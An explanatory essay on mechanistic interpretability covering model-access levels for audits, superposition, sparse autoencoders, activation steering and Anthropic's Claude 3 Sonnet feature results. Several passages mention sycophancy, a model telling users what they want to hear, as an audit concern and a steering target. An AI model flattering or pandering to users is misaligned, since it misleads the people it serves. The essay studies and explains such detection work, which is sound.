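# Interpretability results that required frontier-model access and laboratory compute

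## What it takes to look inside a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network turns its input into its output. Researchers read the numbers that the network computes along the way, propose meanings for them, and test those proposals by predicting or changing what the network does. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. In their view, the field still has a long way to go.

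Many of the field's best-known results since 2024 come from companies that examined their own commercial models. In May 2024, the AI company Anthropic released a version of its model Claude 3 Sonnet to the public for 24 hours that steered most conversations to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its researchers had found the pattern of internal activity associated with the bridge and amplified it. No outsider could have done this, because Anthropic owned the model. But the company also had many processors, a large research team, and people who had shown the method working on a tiny model eight months earlier. Any of these might explain why the result came from Anthropic as well as ownership does, or better.

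### Weights, activations and features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Most of today's models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds numbers using *weights* (also called parameters), which are set during training and stay the same whatever the user types. The numbers a layer computes for a particular token in a particular text are called *activations*, and they change with every prompt. Someone who has the weights can compute any activation for any text, while someone who has only a record of activations can study only the texts in that record.

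Layers pass their results along through the *residual stream*, a list of numbers for each token. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result, so at any layer the list holds contributions from every layer below. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found early layers writing features into small regions of the stream and later layers reading them from there.

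Looking for meaning in single neurons works in some image models but mostly fails in language models, because a neuron (one entry in a layer's list of activations) tends to respond to several unrelated things. Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that the neurons they examined in a small language model fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites this figure along with similar findings from other models. According to Sharkey and colleagues, larger components are no better, since attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, also respond to mixtures, and whole layers are too coarse a unit.

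The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in activation space that appears to represent one concept. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to understand completely. They trained a network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored more than two, in directions that were not all perpendicular.

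If five features are represented by directions spread evenly round a circle, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and one feature at full strength produces a false reading of about 0.3 on each of its nearest neighbours. If the neighbours are seldom active at the same moment, the network can remove these false readings by subtracting a little from every reading and setting anything below zero to zero. A large model's residual stream has thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions. However, Elhage and colleagues warned that for their toy results "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

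If real models do work this way, researchers need a method for recovering the directions. Most of the results since 2024 have relied on the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second, two-layer network that learns to rebuild each list of activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a very large set. Training rewards it for a close match and for using few features at a time. Researchers don't specify the features in advance; they look afterwards at the texts that make each one active and propose a meaning. They can then use *feature steering*, the technique behind the bridge model, to set a feature to a chosen value while the model runs and see how the output changes.

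A *circuit* is a set of features or neurons, and the connections between them, that carries out some step of the computation. Circuits can work in ways a person wouldn't guess. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock face. It used Fourier transforms, a method researchers identified only in retrospect.

All of these procedures take activations as their raw material, and companies that sell the use of a model do not normally sell those.

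### The ladder of access

Most people who use a proprietary model from their own software do so through an application programming interface (API), which takes in text and returns text. Each permission beyond that allows some kind of interpretability work.

| Level of access | What a researcher can do | Interpretability work that becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Text through an API | Send prompts and read replies | Guesses about mechanism from behaviour alone |
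| Token probabilities | See how likely the model rates each next token | Finer measurement of how a change in the prompt shifts the output |
| Activations | Read the internal numbers for a given text and, with permission to write, replace them during a run | SAEs and other detectors of concepts; with writing, feature steering and tests of cause and effect |
| Weights | Run the model freely, take it apart, compute gradients (how much each internal number affects a result) | Detailed tracing of circuits, and everything above without asking anyone |
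| Fine-tuning | Train the model further | Comparing the internals before and after; planting a known behaviour to see whether a method finds it |
| Training data | Search the text that the model learned from | Tracing a feature or a habit to its source |
| Right to serve an altered model | Put the changed model in front of the public | Public demonstration, and evidence from many users at once |

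*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the standard argument for going beyond the first two levels. In the paper, a black box is a system that an auditor can only query. Queries can reveal a failure but can hardly rule one out, since nobody can try more than a small fraction of the possible inputs. Asking the model to explain itself does not help much either, because the reasons language models give tend not to match the computation that produced the answer.

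The best example from Casper and colleagues concerns sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. An auditor might worry that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. An auditor who sees only text can collect pairs of answers and look for a slant. Access to activations also lets the auditor train a classifier to tell from the model's internal state which kind of user is talking. If no classifier can do this, that is stronger evidence that the model will not pander to users' politics than any number of example answers, though Casper and colleagues grant that such methods are imperfect.

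*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and points out that its results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice, regardless of its internal workings. That is an advantage for someone who wants to know what a product does, but little help to someone making a claim about the model's internals.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed what kinds of model access researchers had used in 66 AI safety papers, 25 of them on interpretability. (A frontier model is one of the most capable at the time.) Of the 25, 14 studied models built by the researchers or their own organisation, 9 studied models that anyone could download, and 2 mixed several kinds of access. None relied on an API alone. One researcher they interviewed said that for interpretability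 "you'd need everything".

The zero is solid, but the 14 is weaker evidence than it seems. Bucknall and Trager started with the publications of five AI companies and research groups, then added papers that cited those, which biases the sample towards in-house work. They also counted a model as internal whenever the researchers' organisation had built it, even if it was a toy model that any university could have trained. The count therefore shows that interpretability research needs access to a model's internals, but not that the model had to be a commercial one.

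The table's order of access levels does not always hold. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an API without showing them any activations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) accordingly places fine-tuning on one's own data in a middle tier, alongside a limited view of activations, and allows redefining the training objective only in the top tier. Casper and colleagues treat all fine-tuning as unavailable to a user who sees only outputs and probabilities. Bucknall and Trager separate reading from writing. A researcher could learn something by switching off a component without seeing its value. It is therefore necessary to establish which permissions each result used.

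Casper and colleagues also describe de facto white-box access, in which an outsider can run any procedure on a model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers. An outsider with that access to Claude 3 Sonnet, and enough computing time, could have trained an SAE on it and steered it. Owning a model is therefore one way to get access to its internals, but a company could in principle grant the same access to people it does not employ.

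*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outsiders' access to model internals as highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion. Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators can often only query the model, and often for days rather than weeks. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research and the British government's AI institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Companies have reason to be reluctant, because even token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct parts of the model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the bridge demonstration, withholds even the size of Claude 3 Sonnet.

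These classifications reasonably leave out the last row of the table, the right to publish a changed model, because they deal only with studying models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters are free to download and run) gets that right, within the terms of the licence, and usually everything else in the table except the training data. Only Anthropic could grant the right to publish a changed version of Claude.

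### Four explanations and a test

Four things might explain why a result came from a company:

- *Access* is the ability to read and change the internals of the model in question, whether through ownership or by permission.
- *Compute* is the processing power needed to run the model over a large body of text and to train the SAE or other tool on what comes out. For SAEs, Templeton and colleagues report that the cost grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps.
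- *Team size* is the number of people at work on one result, engineers included. *Scaling Monosemanticity* lists 26 authors.
- *Talent* is the skill and ideas of particular people, which a bigger team or budget does not automatically supply.

Talent is the hardest of these factors to isolate, because companies hire the people who invent the methods. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that academic researchers can have the expertise to scrutinise compute-intensive models and recommends giving them access. That suggests not all the expertise is in industry, although evaluating a large model takes different skills from training a sparse autoencoder with millions of features on one.

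A factor was necessary if the result would not have appeared without it, even with the other three in place. A factor was sufficient if it would have produced the result by itself, which is a much stronger claim and probably true of none of the four.

In 2023, researchers at the leading companies already had the weights of their own largest models, but the people Bucknall and Trager interviewed described a field that worked mostly on toy models, some of them one-layer transformers with as few as four attention heads. One interviewee thought that no technique was mature enough to be "computationally doable for the largest models", and Bucknall and Trager concluded that a lack of access to large models was not yet what limited interpretability. Seven months later, Anthropic published its results on Claude 3 Sonnet. Access alone had not produced such results earlier, so it was not sufficient,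 though it may still have been necessary.

The test is hard to apply because the four factors tend to occur together. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford the processors and the salaries, so there are few clean cases in which only one factor was missing. Removing a factor might also only delay a result. A team of five might have needed years to do what a team of 26 did in eight months, and I think a smaller team would more likely have delayed a result than prevented it.

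Whether a result required access to a proprietary model also depends on how the result is worded. Nobody can establish that "Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge" without that model, so access is necessary by definition and we learn nothing from applying the test. Templeton and colleagues started from a more general question, whether sparse autoencoders find interpretable features in large language models. Their method had worked on small transformers, but it might have failed on large ones for engineering reasons or because large models operate differently. They tested it on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized production model (a model that a company serves to its customers), but another model of similar scale would have done as well. Establishing the general claim therefore required access to a proprietary model only if no open-weight model was large enough.

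Some general claims require a model with a particular ability, not just a large model. Proprietary access can be necessary for these claims as long as open-weight models lack the ability. Seven of Bucknall and Trager's twelve interviewees brought up abilities that appear only in the most capable models. One gave the example of variable binding, in which the user tells the model to let *x* and *y* stand for certain words and then keeps using the letters. GPT-4 did this easily, while the open models of the time struggled, and the researcher wondered whether it was worth looking for the mechanism of something that a model could not properly do.

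Researchers have to test how far findings about one model apply to another. *Zoom in* (Olah et al., 2020) proposed that similar features and circuits appear across different models, a claim known as universality. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah described the same features and circuits forming in networks with different architectures and training data, but he was talking about networks that process images. If universality holds for language models, much of what researchers learn from an open-weight model will carry over to Claude, and proprietary access adds less to general knowledge. If it holds only loosely, findings about Claude apply only to Claude, and researchers need access to each company's model to examine it.

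## 2020 to 2023: the methods begin on small models

### From image networks to superposition

Olah et al., at OpenAI, studied InceptionV1, a published network that sorts photographs into categories. Neurons that respond to curves provided some of their best evidence that a network's parts can be understood. Images optimised to excite one of these neurons showed curves, and the photographs that excited it most contained curves at the expected angle. The researchers also worked out from the weights how the network detects curves. They then built a replacement by setting its weights by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

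Other neurons were harder to explain. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah et al. call such neurons polysemantic. They also make connections between layers harder to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the connection between them could mean 25 different things. In one case, the mixing seemed to serve a purpose. A neuron in one layer detected cars, and the next layer spread that signal over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. As long as cars and dogs don't appear together, later layers can still tell them apart, and the network needs one fewer neuron. Olah et al. call this superposition.

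In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic and Harvard reproduced superposition in toy networks, using synthetic data. Researchers then had two main options: try to train models that never developed superposition, or leave the model unchanged and separate the features afterwards. Anthropic spent a good deal of time on the first, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards Monosemanticity* why they gave it up.

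Suppose that four features occur equally often, each requiring a different next token, and that the model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and splits its prediction evenly among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss (the penalty for poor predictions) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features, even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues concluded that they would have to separate the features after training.

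### Dictionary learning comes to the transformer

The sparse autoencoder learns a set of feature directions, called a dictionary. It is a form of dictionary learning, a technique older than language models. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed that the visual cortex might work in a similar way. Olshausen also co-wrote an early paper applying dictionary learning to transformers, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Yun and colleagues learned one dictionary for the outputs of all of a transformer's layers and interpreted each direction by collecting the texts that activated it most. According to Bricken and colleagues, the model had 12 layers and the dictionary had fewer features than dimensions, which was too few to separate all the features in superposition.

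Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), working at the AI safety company Conjecture, supplied the tool that later work adopted, the sparse autoencoder, in the forum post *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They built artificial activations from features they had chosen, so that they knew the right answer, and checked whether a sparse autoencoder could recover those features. This very simple method could, contrary to some of their initial expectations. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a replication post from the following year, reports that the technique had struggled on real models at first, and that an update using a language model with a 16-dimensional residual stream showed promise "at least for extremely small models".

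Conjecture kept its code proprietary, so the replicators wrote and published their own. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic also replicated the work. Conjecture's code was a short program that others could rebuild from its description, which is not true of a large language model.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a version that fits on three lines. For an activation vector **x**, the autoencoder computes

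**c** = ReLU(M**x** + **b**)

**x̂** = Mᵀ**c**

and training adjusts M and **b** to minimise

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + α‖**c**‖₁

Each row of the matrix M is the direction of one feature, and **c** lists how active each feature is. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, which lets most features stay off. In the last line, the first term penalizes a poor match, the second penalizes active features, and α sets the weight of the second. When Cunningham and colleagues varied α, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, and no setting was plainly best. They took this as some evidence that activations have no single correct decomposition.

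### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

People can't label thousands of features by hand, so they usually automate the labeling with a method that came from work on neurons. In May 2023, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to explain the neurons of GPT-2, an older model that OpenAI had released for download. GPT-4 processed passages on which a neuron fired and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. A language model then used only that explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of other passages. The explanation was scored by how closely the predictions matched the real activations.

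OpenAI's announcement of the same title covers all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. A little over 1,000 of them, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. GPT-4 also did worse than human explainers, and the technique worked less well on larger models. Some of the low scores are probably due to the neurons rather than GPT-4, since a neuron with several unrelated meanings has no good short explanation.

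A high score shows that an explanation matches when a neuron fires, but the explanation could still fail on unfamiliar text, and it doesn't describe how the neuron affects the output, as OpenAI acknowledged. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether a neuron fired on all the texts about a concept and no others, and whether the neuron played a causal role in how the model handled the concept. The paper found problems with even the most confident of GPT-4's explanations.

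This work used a frontier model, GPT-4, to study a model that anyone could download. It didn't require access to GPT-4's activations, and OpenAI published its data along with code that ran through its public API. However, the prediction step uses token probabilities, which OpenAI returned to outsiders for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4. Cunningham and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write the explanations and GPT-3.5 make the predictions.

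### Two teams and one method

In September and October 2023, two groups published evidence that sparse autoencoders could find readable features in language models. One was a small collaboration across several non-commercial organisations, and the other was Anthropic's interpretability team.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 5 | 24 |
| Affiliations | EleutherAI, MATS, Bristol AI Safety Centre, Apollo Research | Anthropic |
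| Model studied | Mainly Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, both open-weight | A one-layer transformer that the team trained itself |
| Activations | Mainly the residual stream (512 or 1,024 numbers per token) | The MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately (512 neurons) |
| Activation vectors used for training | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Dictionary size | Half to eight times the number of dimensions, or 256 to 4,096 features on the smaller model | 512 to 131,072 features |
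| Who judged the features | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | A human annotator and Claude |

Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 features from each layer and compared them with random directions, single entries of the residual stream, and the output of two standard statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. The autoencoder's features scored highest on average, but their lead shrank in the later layers and almost disappeared by the last. Scores varied among the first five features in one dictionary, which come in arbitrary order. GPT-4's explanation "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and one about the letter W scored 0.55. The explanation "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means that the predicted activations were slightly negatively correlated with the actual ones.

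The researchers also tested whether the features took part in the model's computation. They gave Pythia-410M a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, so the natural next word is "Bob". They then ran the model on the same sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", saved the feature values, and copied some of them into the original run. They needed to copy fewer sparse features than principal components to bring the model's prediction equally close to its prediction for the Vanessa sentence.

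However, the dictionaries missed a good deal. When the researchers replaced one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. This is roughly the difference between choosing among 25 equally likely tokens and choosing among 40.

Bricken and colleagues relied more on human judgement. One of them, Adam Jermyn, scored 162 features and neurons on a scale that ran up to 14, without knowing which was which. The median score was 0 for neurons, which meant he couldn't form a hypothesis, and 12 for features, which he scored separately at different strengths of activation. In another test, Claude read an explanation of a feature or neuron and judged which tokens it would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

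Their most thorough example is a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% where it is strongly active. No single neuron did the same job, and the one that tracked the feature most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers switched the feature off, the model got worse at predicting Arabic. They also gave the model the numbers 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value, an early case of feature steering. In these experiments, the generated text matched their interpretation of the feature.

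Larger dictionaries divided features more finely. The dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits, and the dictionary with 4,096 had three. One responded more strongly to letters and another to digits. The researchers understood the third only after decoding the strings that activated it most strongly and finding that they contained ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting, and it suggests that a model may have no definite number of features. Larger dictionaries also preserved more of the MLP's contribution to the model's predictions, from 79% with 4,096 features to 94.5% with 131,072.

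An autoencoder might pick up patterns in the text rather than what the network has learned. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their transformer and trained a dictionary on the result. Many of the features fired on a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of others. But the later paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found broadly similar quality metrics for random and trained transformers, so good scores are weak evidence that a trained model uses the features. The interventions are better evidence. Removing the Arabic feature harms predictions of Arabic, which patterns in the text alone would not explain, because the autoencoder never sees the model's output during training.

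Anthropic's team was almost five times as large as Cunningham and colleagues' and trained on at least 160 times as many activation vectors. One of the smaller team's training runs took less than an hour on a single A40, a data-centre graphics processor. The cloud company CoreWeave provided their computing, and OpenAI gave them credits for the scoring. Both groups' main finding was that these features are easier to interpret than the obvious alternatives. Anthropic used its extra resources to train very large dictionaries, have people score features carefully and publish visualisations of every feature. Bricken and colleagues also report that more training data made features "subjectively 'sharper'", but they give no controlled measurement of this.

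Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic acknowledged that findings from a one-layer transformer might not carry over to deeper ones, but they cited as grounds for confidence a smaller outside team's work on multilayer models, which were more realistic. They also credited Sharkey, Braun and Millidge with concentrating on sparse autoencoders when Anthropic was still exploring them as one of several approaches.

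Neither result required a proprietary model. Anthropic trained its transformer on the Pile, a public text dataset, to make the experiments easier to reproduce. Before publication, Neel Nanda, a researcher outside the company, repeated the core experiment on an open-source one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of the features were interpretable. He released two trained autoencoders and a tutorial. Anthropic used Claude to help with scoring, and the other team used GPT-4, but both models only read and wrote text.

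### Steering without a dictionary

Researchers were also learning to change a model's behaviour without an autoencoder. They ran the model on two contrasting prompts, recorded the activations at a chosen layer, and subtracted one set from the other. They then multiplied the difference by some factor and added it to the residual stream while the model processed a new prompt. This method required no training and left the weights unchanged.

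In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) worked with GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. They subtracted its activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference to the model's activations as it continued the words "I hate you because". The model wrote a declaration of love instead of the insult it would otherwise have produced.

The difference in activations between two short prompts also reflects whatever else distinguishes them. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) reduced this problem in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* by averaging over many pairs. Each pair repeated a multiple-choice question with two different answers, only one of which showed a behaviour such as sycophancy. They used the chat versions of Llama 2, which Meta had released for download. On new questions, adding the averaged difference made the models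 more likely to choose the answer that showed the behaviour, and subtracting it made them less likely to.

Both studies used open-weight models and little compute. The main limitation compared with an autoencoder is that the researcher has to know what to look for. A researcher can write prompts about sycophancy to look for its direction, but nobody would have written prompts to find a feature for base64 strings that contain ordinary text.

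### Would it work on a large model?

At the end of 2023, no published result showed that a sparse autoencoder would produce readable features from a model as large as those companies sold. Bricken and colleagues described whether the method would work at that size as one of the most important questions for the field. They were hopeful, partly because of Cunningham and colleagues' results and their own preliminary ones, but worried about the cost.

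Bricken and colleagues gave the example of an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons and a dictionary 100 times as large, or a million features. Each feature needs 10,000 numbers to detect it and another 10,000 to write it back, or about 20 billion parameters in total for a single layer. Many features would also be so rare that the autoencoder might have to be trained on a substantial share of the model's own training text for them to appear often enough. Bricken and colleagues thought the autoencoder could take more compute to train than the model it was meant to explain.

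Cunningham and colleagues had written that their approach used orders of magnitude less compute than training the original models. A small dictionary can recover common features with little compute, but the rare ones account for most of the compute needed. Nobody knew how fast that requirement would grow. Even in the one-layer model, larger dictionaries kept revealing rarer features, and there were no scaling laws (formulas that predict results from size and compute) for estimating how large a dictionary a bigger model would need. There was also no agreed measure of success, and Bricken and colleagues still trusted human judgement above any metric they had.

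They saw an advantage for companies like their own if the remaining obstacle was "a difficult engineering and scaling problem", since frontier laboratories had experience with those. Access to a large model was less of an obstacle, because Meta had released a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 in July 2023. But trying the method on a model that size would have needed a great deal of computing, with no assurance that the features would make sense.

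## May 2024: 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet

On 21 May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported that they had trained sparse autoencoders on version 3.0 of Claude 3 Sonnet and found features they could interpret. Anthropic had released the model eleven weeks earlier and was still selling it. They worked on the fine-tuned model that customers used, and they report that the method also works on the base model. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) reported that week that Anthropic called the result "the first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade large language model". That claim depends mostly on the words "modern" and "production-grade", since several groups had already looked in detail inside smaller models.

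### The autoencoder

The researchers took the residual stream halfway through Sonnet. For each token this gives a list **x** of D numbers, where D is the width of the stream. They multiplied all the lists by a single constant so that the average squared length came to D, which lets the same training settings work on models of different sizes. An autoencoder with F features then computes

fᵢ(**x**) = ReLU(**w**ᵢ · **x** + aᵢ), for each feature i from 1 to F

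**x̂** = **b** + Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

The first line is the encoder. Each feature has its own list of weights **w**ᵢ, and **w**ᵢ · **x** measures how well the activations **x** match those weights. A negative aᵢ acts as a threshold, so a weak match leaves the feature off. The second line is the decoder, which starts from a constant list **b** and adds the direction **d**ᵢ of every active feature, multiplied by how active the feature is. Cunningham and colleagues had used one matrix for both the encoder and the decoder. Anthropic's version learns a separate matrix for each, so the direction used to detect a concept can differ slightly from the one used to write it back.

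Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

L = average over **x** of [ ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) ‖**d**ᵢ‖ ]

As in the earlier version, the first term penalises a poor match and the second penalises active features, with λ in place of α.

The factor ‖**d**ᵢ‖, the length of the feature's direction, prevents training from lowering the penalty by rescaling a feature without making it sparser. Suppose a feature has a value of 10 and a direction of length 1. Without the factor, training could shrink the value to 1 and stretch the direction to length 10. The reconstruction would stay the same, but the penalty would fall by nine tenths. In 2023 Anthropic prevented this by fixing every direction at length 1. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal notes from April, describes letting the lengths vary and including them in the penalty instead, and calls this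 probably the team's most important improvement since the one-layer work.

In the same notes, raising λ from 2 to 10 cut the average number of active features per token from 82 to 9 and raised the normalised reconstruction error from 0.10 to 0.25. These results are for autoencoders with 131,072 features on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer. Templeton and colleagues used a λ of 5 for Sonnet. They chose that value because its features seemed most useful, not on the basis of any principle. The penalty also lowers the values of features that should be active, so the autoencoder systematically underestimates them. This effect is called shrinkage. Templeton and colleagues believe it does significant harm, and they had not found a fix they were happy with.

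They chose the middle of the residual stream for three reasons. It is narrower than the MLP layers, so training on it takes less compute. They expected abstract concepts to appear about halfway through the model. They also suspected that a large model often spreads one feature over several layers, which they call cross-layer superposition. Because the residual stream is a running sum, it combines the parts of a feature that earlier layers contribute, but it doesn't include the parts that later layers add.

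They trained three autoencoders.

| Dictionary size | Dead features | Live features (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

Most of the 34 million features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. This test can't distinguish a dead feature from a very rare one. In April the team had reported that its training recipe left fewer than 1% of features dead, so the recipe evidently didn't work as well for the bigger dictionaries on Sonnet.

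In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, which for the largest dictionary is under one in 100,000. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations. The unexplained part, up to 35%, could be important.

### How the team chose the sizes

A run of this size takes too much compute to repeat many times with different settings. The researchers instead predicted good settings from runs that used less compute, using a method from language model training.

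Training compute grows with the number of features times the number of training steps, so the compute needed to train one million features for 200,000 steps could instead train two million features for 100,000 steps. The team trained many smaller autoencoders with different combinations and recorded which one gave the lowest loss at each level of compute. The lowest loss fell approximately as a power law, meaning that each doubling of compute reduced it by about the same proportion. The best number of features and the best number of steps also followed power laws, with the number of features growing somewhat faster. Each step used new data, so training for more steps also meant training on more text.

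The team used these trends to set the number of steps for the 34-million-feature run. The best learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) fell as compute rose, so they extrapolated that trend too, tried a narrow range of values around the prediction, and kept the best one.

All this assumes that a lower loss means better features. Templeton and colleagues based that assumption only on their informal impression that dictionaries with low loss tended to look more interpretable. But two dictionaries can have nearly the same loss and still break up the model's activity quite differently. In some cases mentioned in the April notes, halving the number of features and training twice as long changed both parts of the loss by less than 1% but reduced the number of features active at once by 30%.

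Anthropic had worked out much of this on models with one to four layers, which a university could train, and published the method a month before the Sonnet results. It also recommended that other groups run the same kind of scaling analysis.

### What the features respond to

The researchers first examined four features that seemed to have simple meanings: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, popular tourist attractions, and transport infrastructure. For each feature, they collected about 1,000 pieces of text on which it was active and had Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, rate how well the text fitted the proposed meaning. They checked a number of the ratings by hand. Where a feature was strongly active, Opus rated the text as highly consistent with the proposed meaning. Weak activity was less specific: the bridge feature was also weakly active on text about other San Francisco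 landmarks, and the transport feature on mechanical instructions about which holes to pass a part through.

These ratings measure specificity, or whether the concept is present when the feature is active. The team had no rigorous way to measure the reverse, whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present. They did find that the bridge feature fired on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, where it was the most active feature on average. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text.

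The team chose those four features because they were easy to interpret, so their ratings are weak evidence about typical features. To assess typical features, the team drew 100 features and 100 neurons at random. Opus explained and scored each one, much as GPT-4 had done for GPT-2's neurons, and the features scored significantly higher. The features also did not simply duplicate individual neurons. For 82% of a random subset of features from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3.

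Neurons are a weak baseline, though, and automated scores can look similar for trained transformers and those with random weights. The team got better evidence by testing some features in detail, both observing their activations and changing their values.

One of these features responds to errors in computer code. Craig Citro, who led the investigation, began with a Python function in which someone had typed "rihgt" for "right". The feature was active almost continuously from the misspelling onwards. It also responded to the same typo in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not respond to "rihgt" in an English sentence about directions, so it was not a general typo detector. It also responded to code errors that involve no misspelling, such as dividing by zero or passing a negative number to a function that can't use one.

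To test whether the feature also affects what Sonnet writes, the researchers split the residual stream into the part the autoencoder reconstructs and the part it misses. At every token, they changed the feature's value in the first part, left the second alone, and ran the later layers on the sum. When they gave Sonnet correct code and held the error feature at three times its highest observed value, Sonnet continued with an invented error message. When they gave it the faulty code and held the feature at minus five times its highest observed value, Sonnet printed 3, the answer the code would have produced without the mistake. When they also added an extra prompt symbol at the end to mark the start of a new line of code, Sonnet rewrote the function correctly. The researchers note that this last result depended on the exact wording of the prompt.

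A second feature, for addition, is active on the name of a function that adds two numbers but not on the name of one that multiplies them. It is also active on a function that only calls another function that adds. Sonnet normally gives 2 as the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2. With the feature set to five times its maximum activation, Sonnet answered 3 and said that the function returned a sum.

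These are good results because the researchers formed their interpretations from text alone and then predicted how the output would change. The weakness is that, to get an interesting effect, they usually had to set a feature well outside its normal range of zero to its maximum, which put Sonnet in a state that ordinary text never produces. They suspect they needed such extreme values because related features normally rise together and they were changing only one.

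### Following a fact through the model

Features can also show intermediate steps in a computation. The team gave Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Getting the answer, Sacramento, requires knowing that Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers and that Los Angeles is in California, and neither fact is in the sentence.

To find the features that mattered, the researchers switched off each active feature in turn and measured how much the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" changed. This takes a separate run for every feature and every token. They also tried a shortcut called attribution, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing a feature without removing it. In the two examples they checked in full, these estimates had a correlation of about 0.8 with the measured effects, compared with 0.12 for the features'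 activity.

The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. This set would have been hard to find by looking at the most active features, because the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation and the California feature 97th. When the researchers instead asked the model about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features still had large effects, but the California and Los Angeles features did not.

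Templeton and colleagues call this a somewhat cherry-picked example. With other prompts, or other wrong answers for comparison, the method found features that were only loosely related to the question or that simply described the input or output. The researchers suspect that in those cases the interesting computation happens before or after the middle layer. Attribution relies on gradients, so the experiment needs more access to the model than reading activations does.

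### Features related to safety

The dictionaries were too large to read through, so the team usually looked for a feature by giving Sonnet a prompt about the subject and listing the features that became active. They often used a second prompt to filter out unrelated features. The features they found included ones for security flaws in code, sycophantic praise, secrecy, scam emails and biological weapons.

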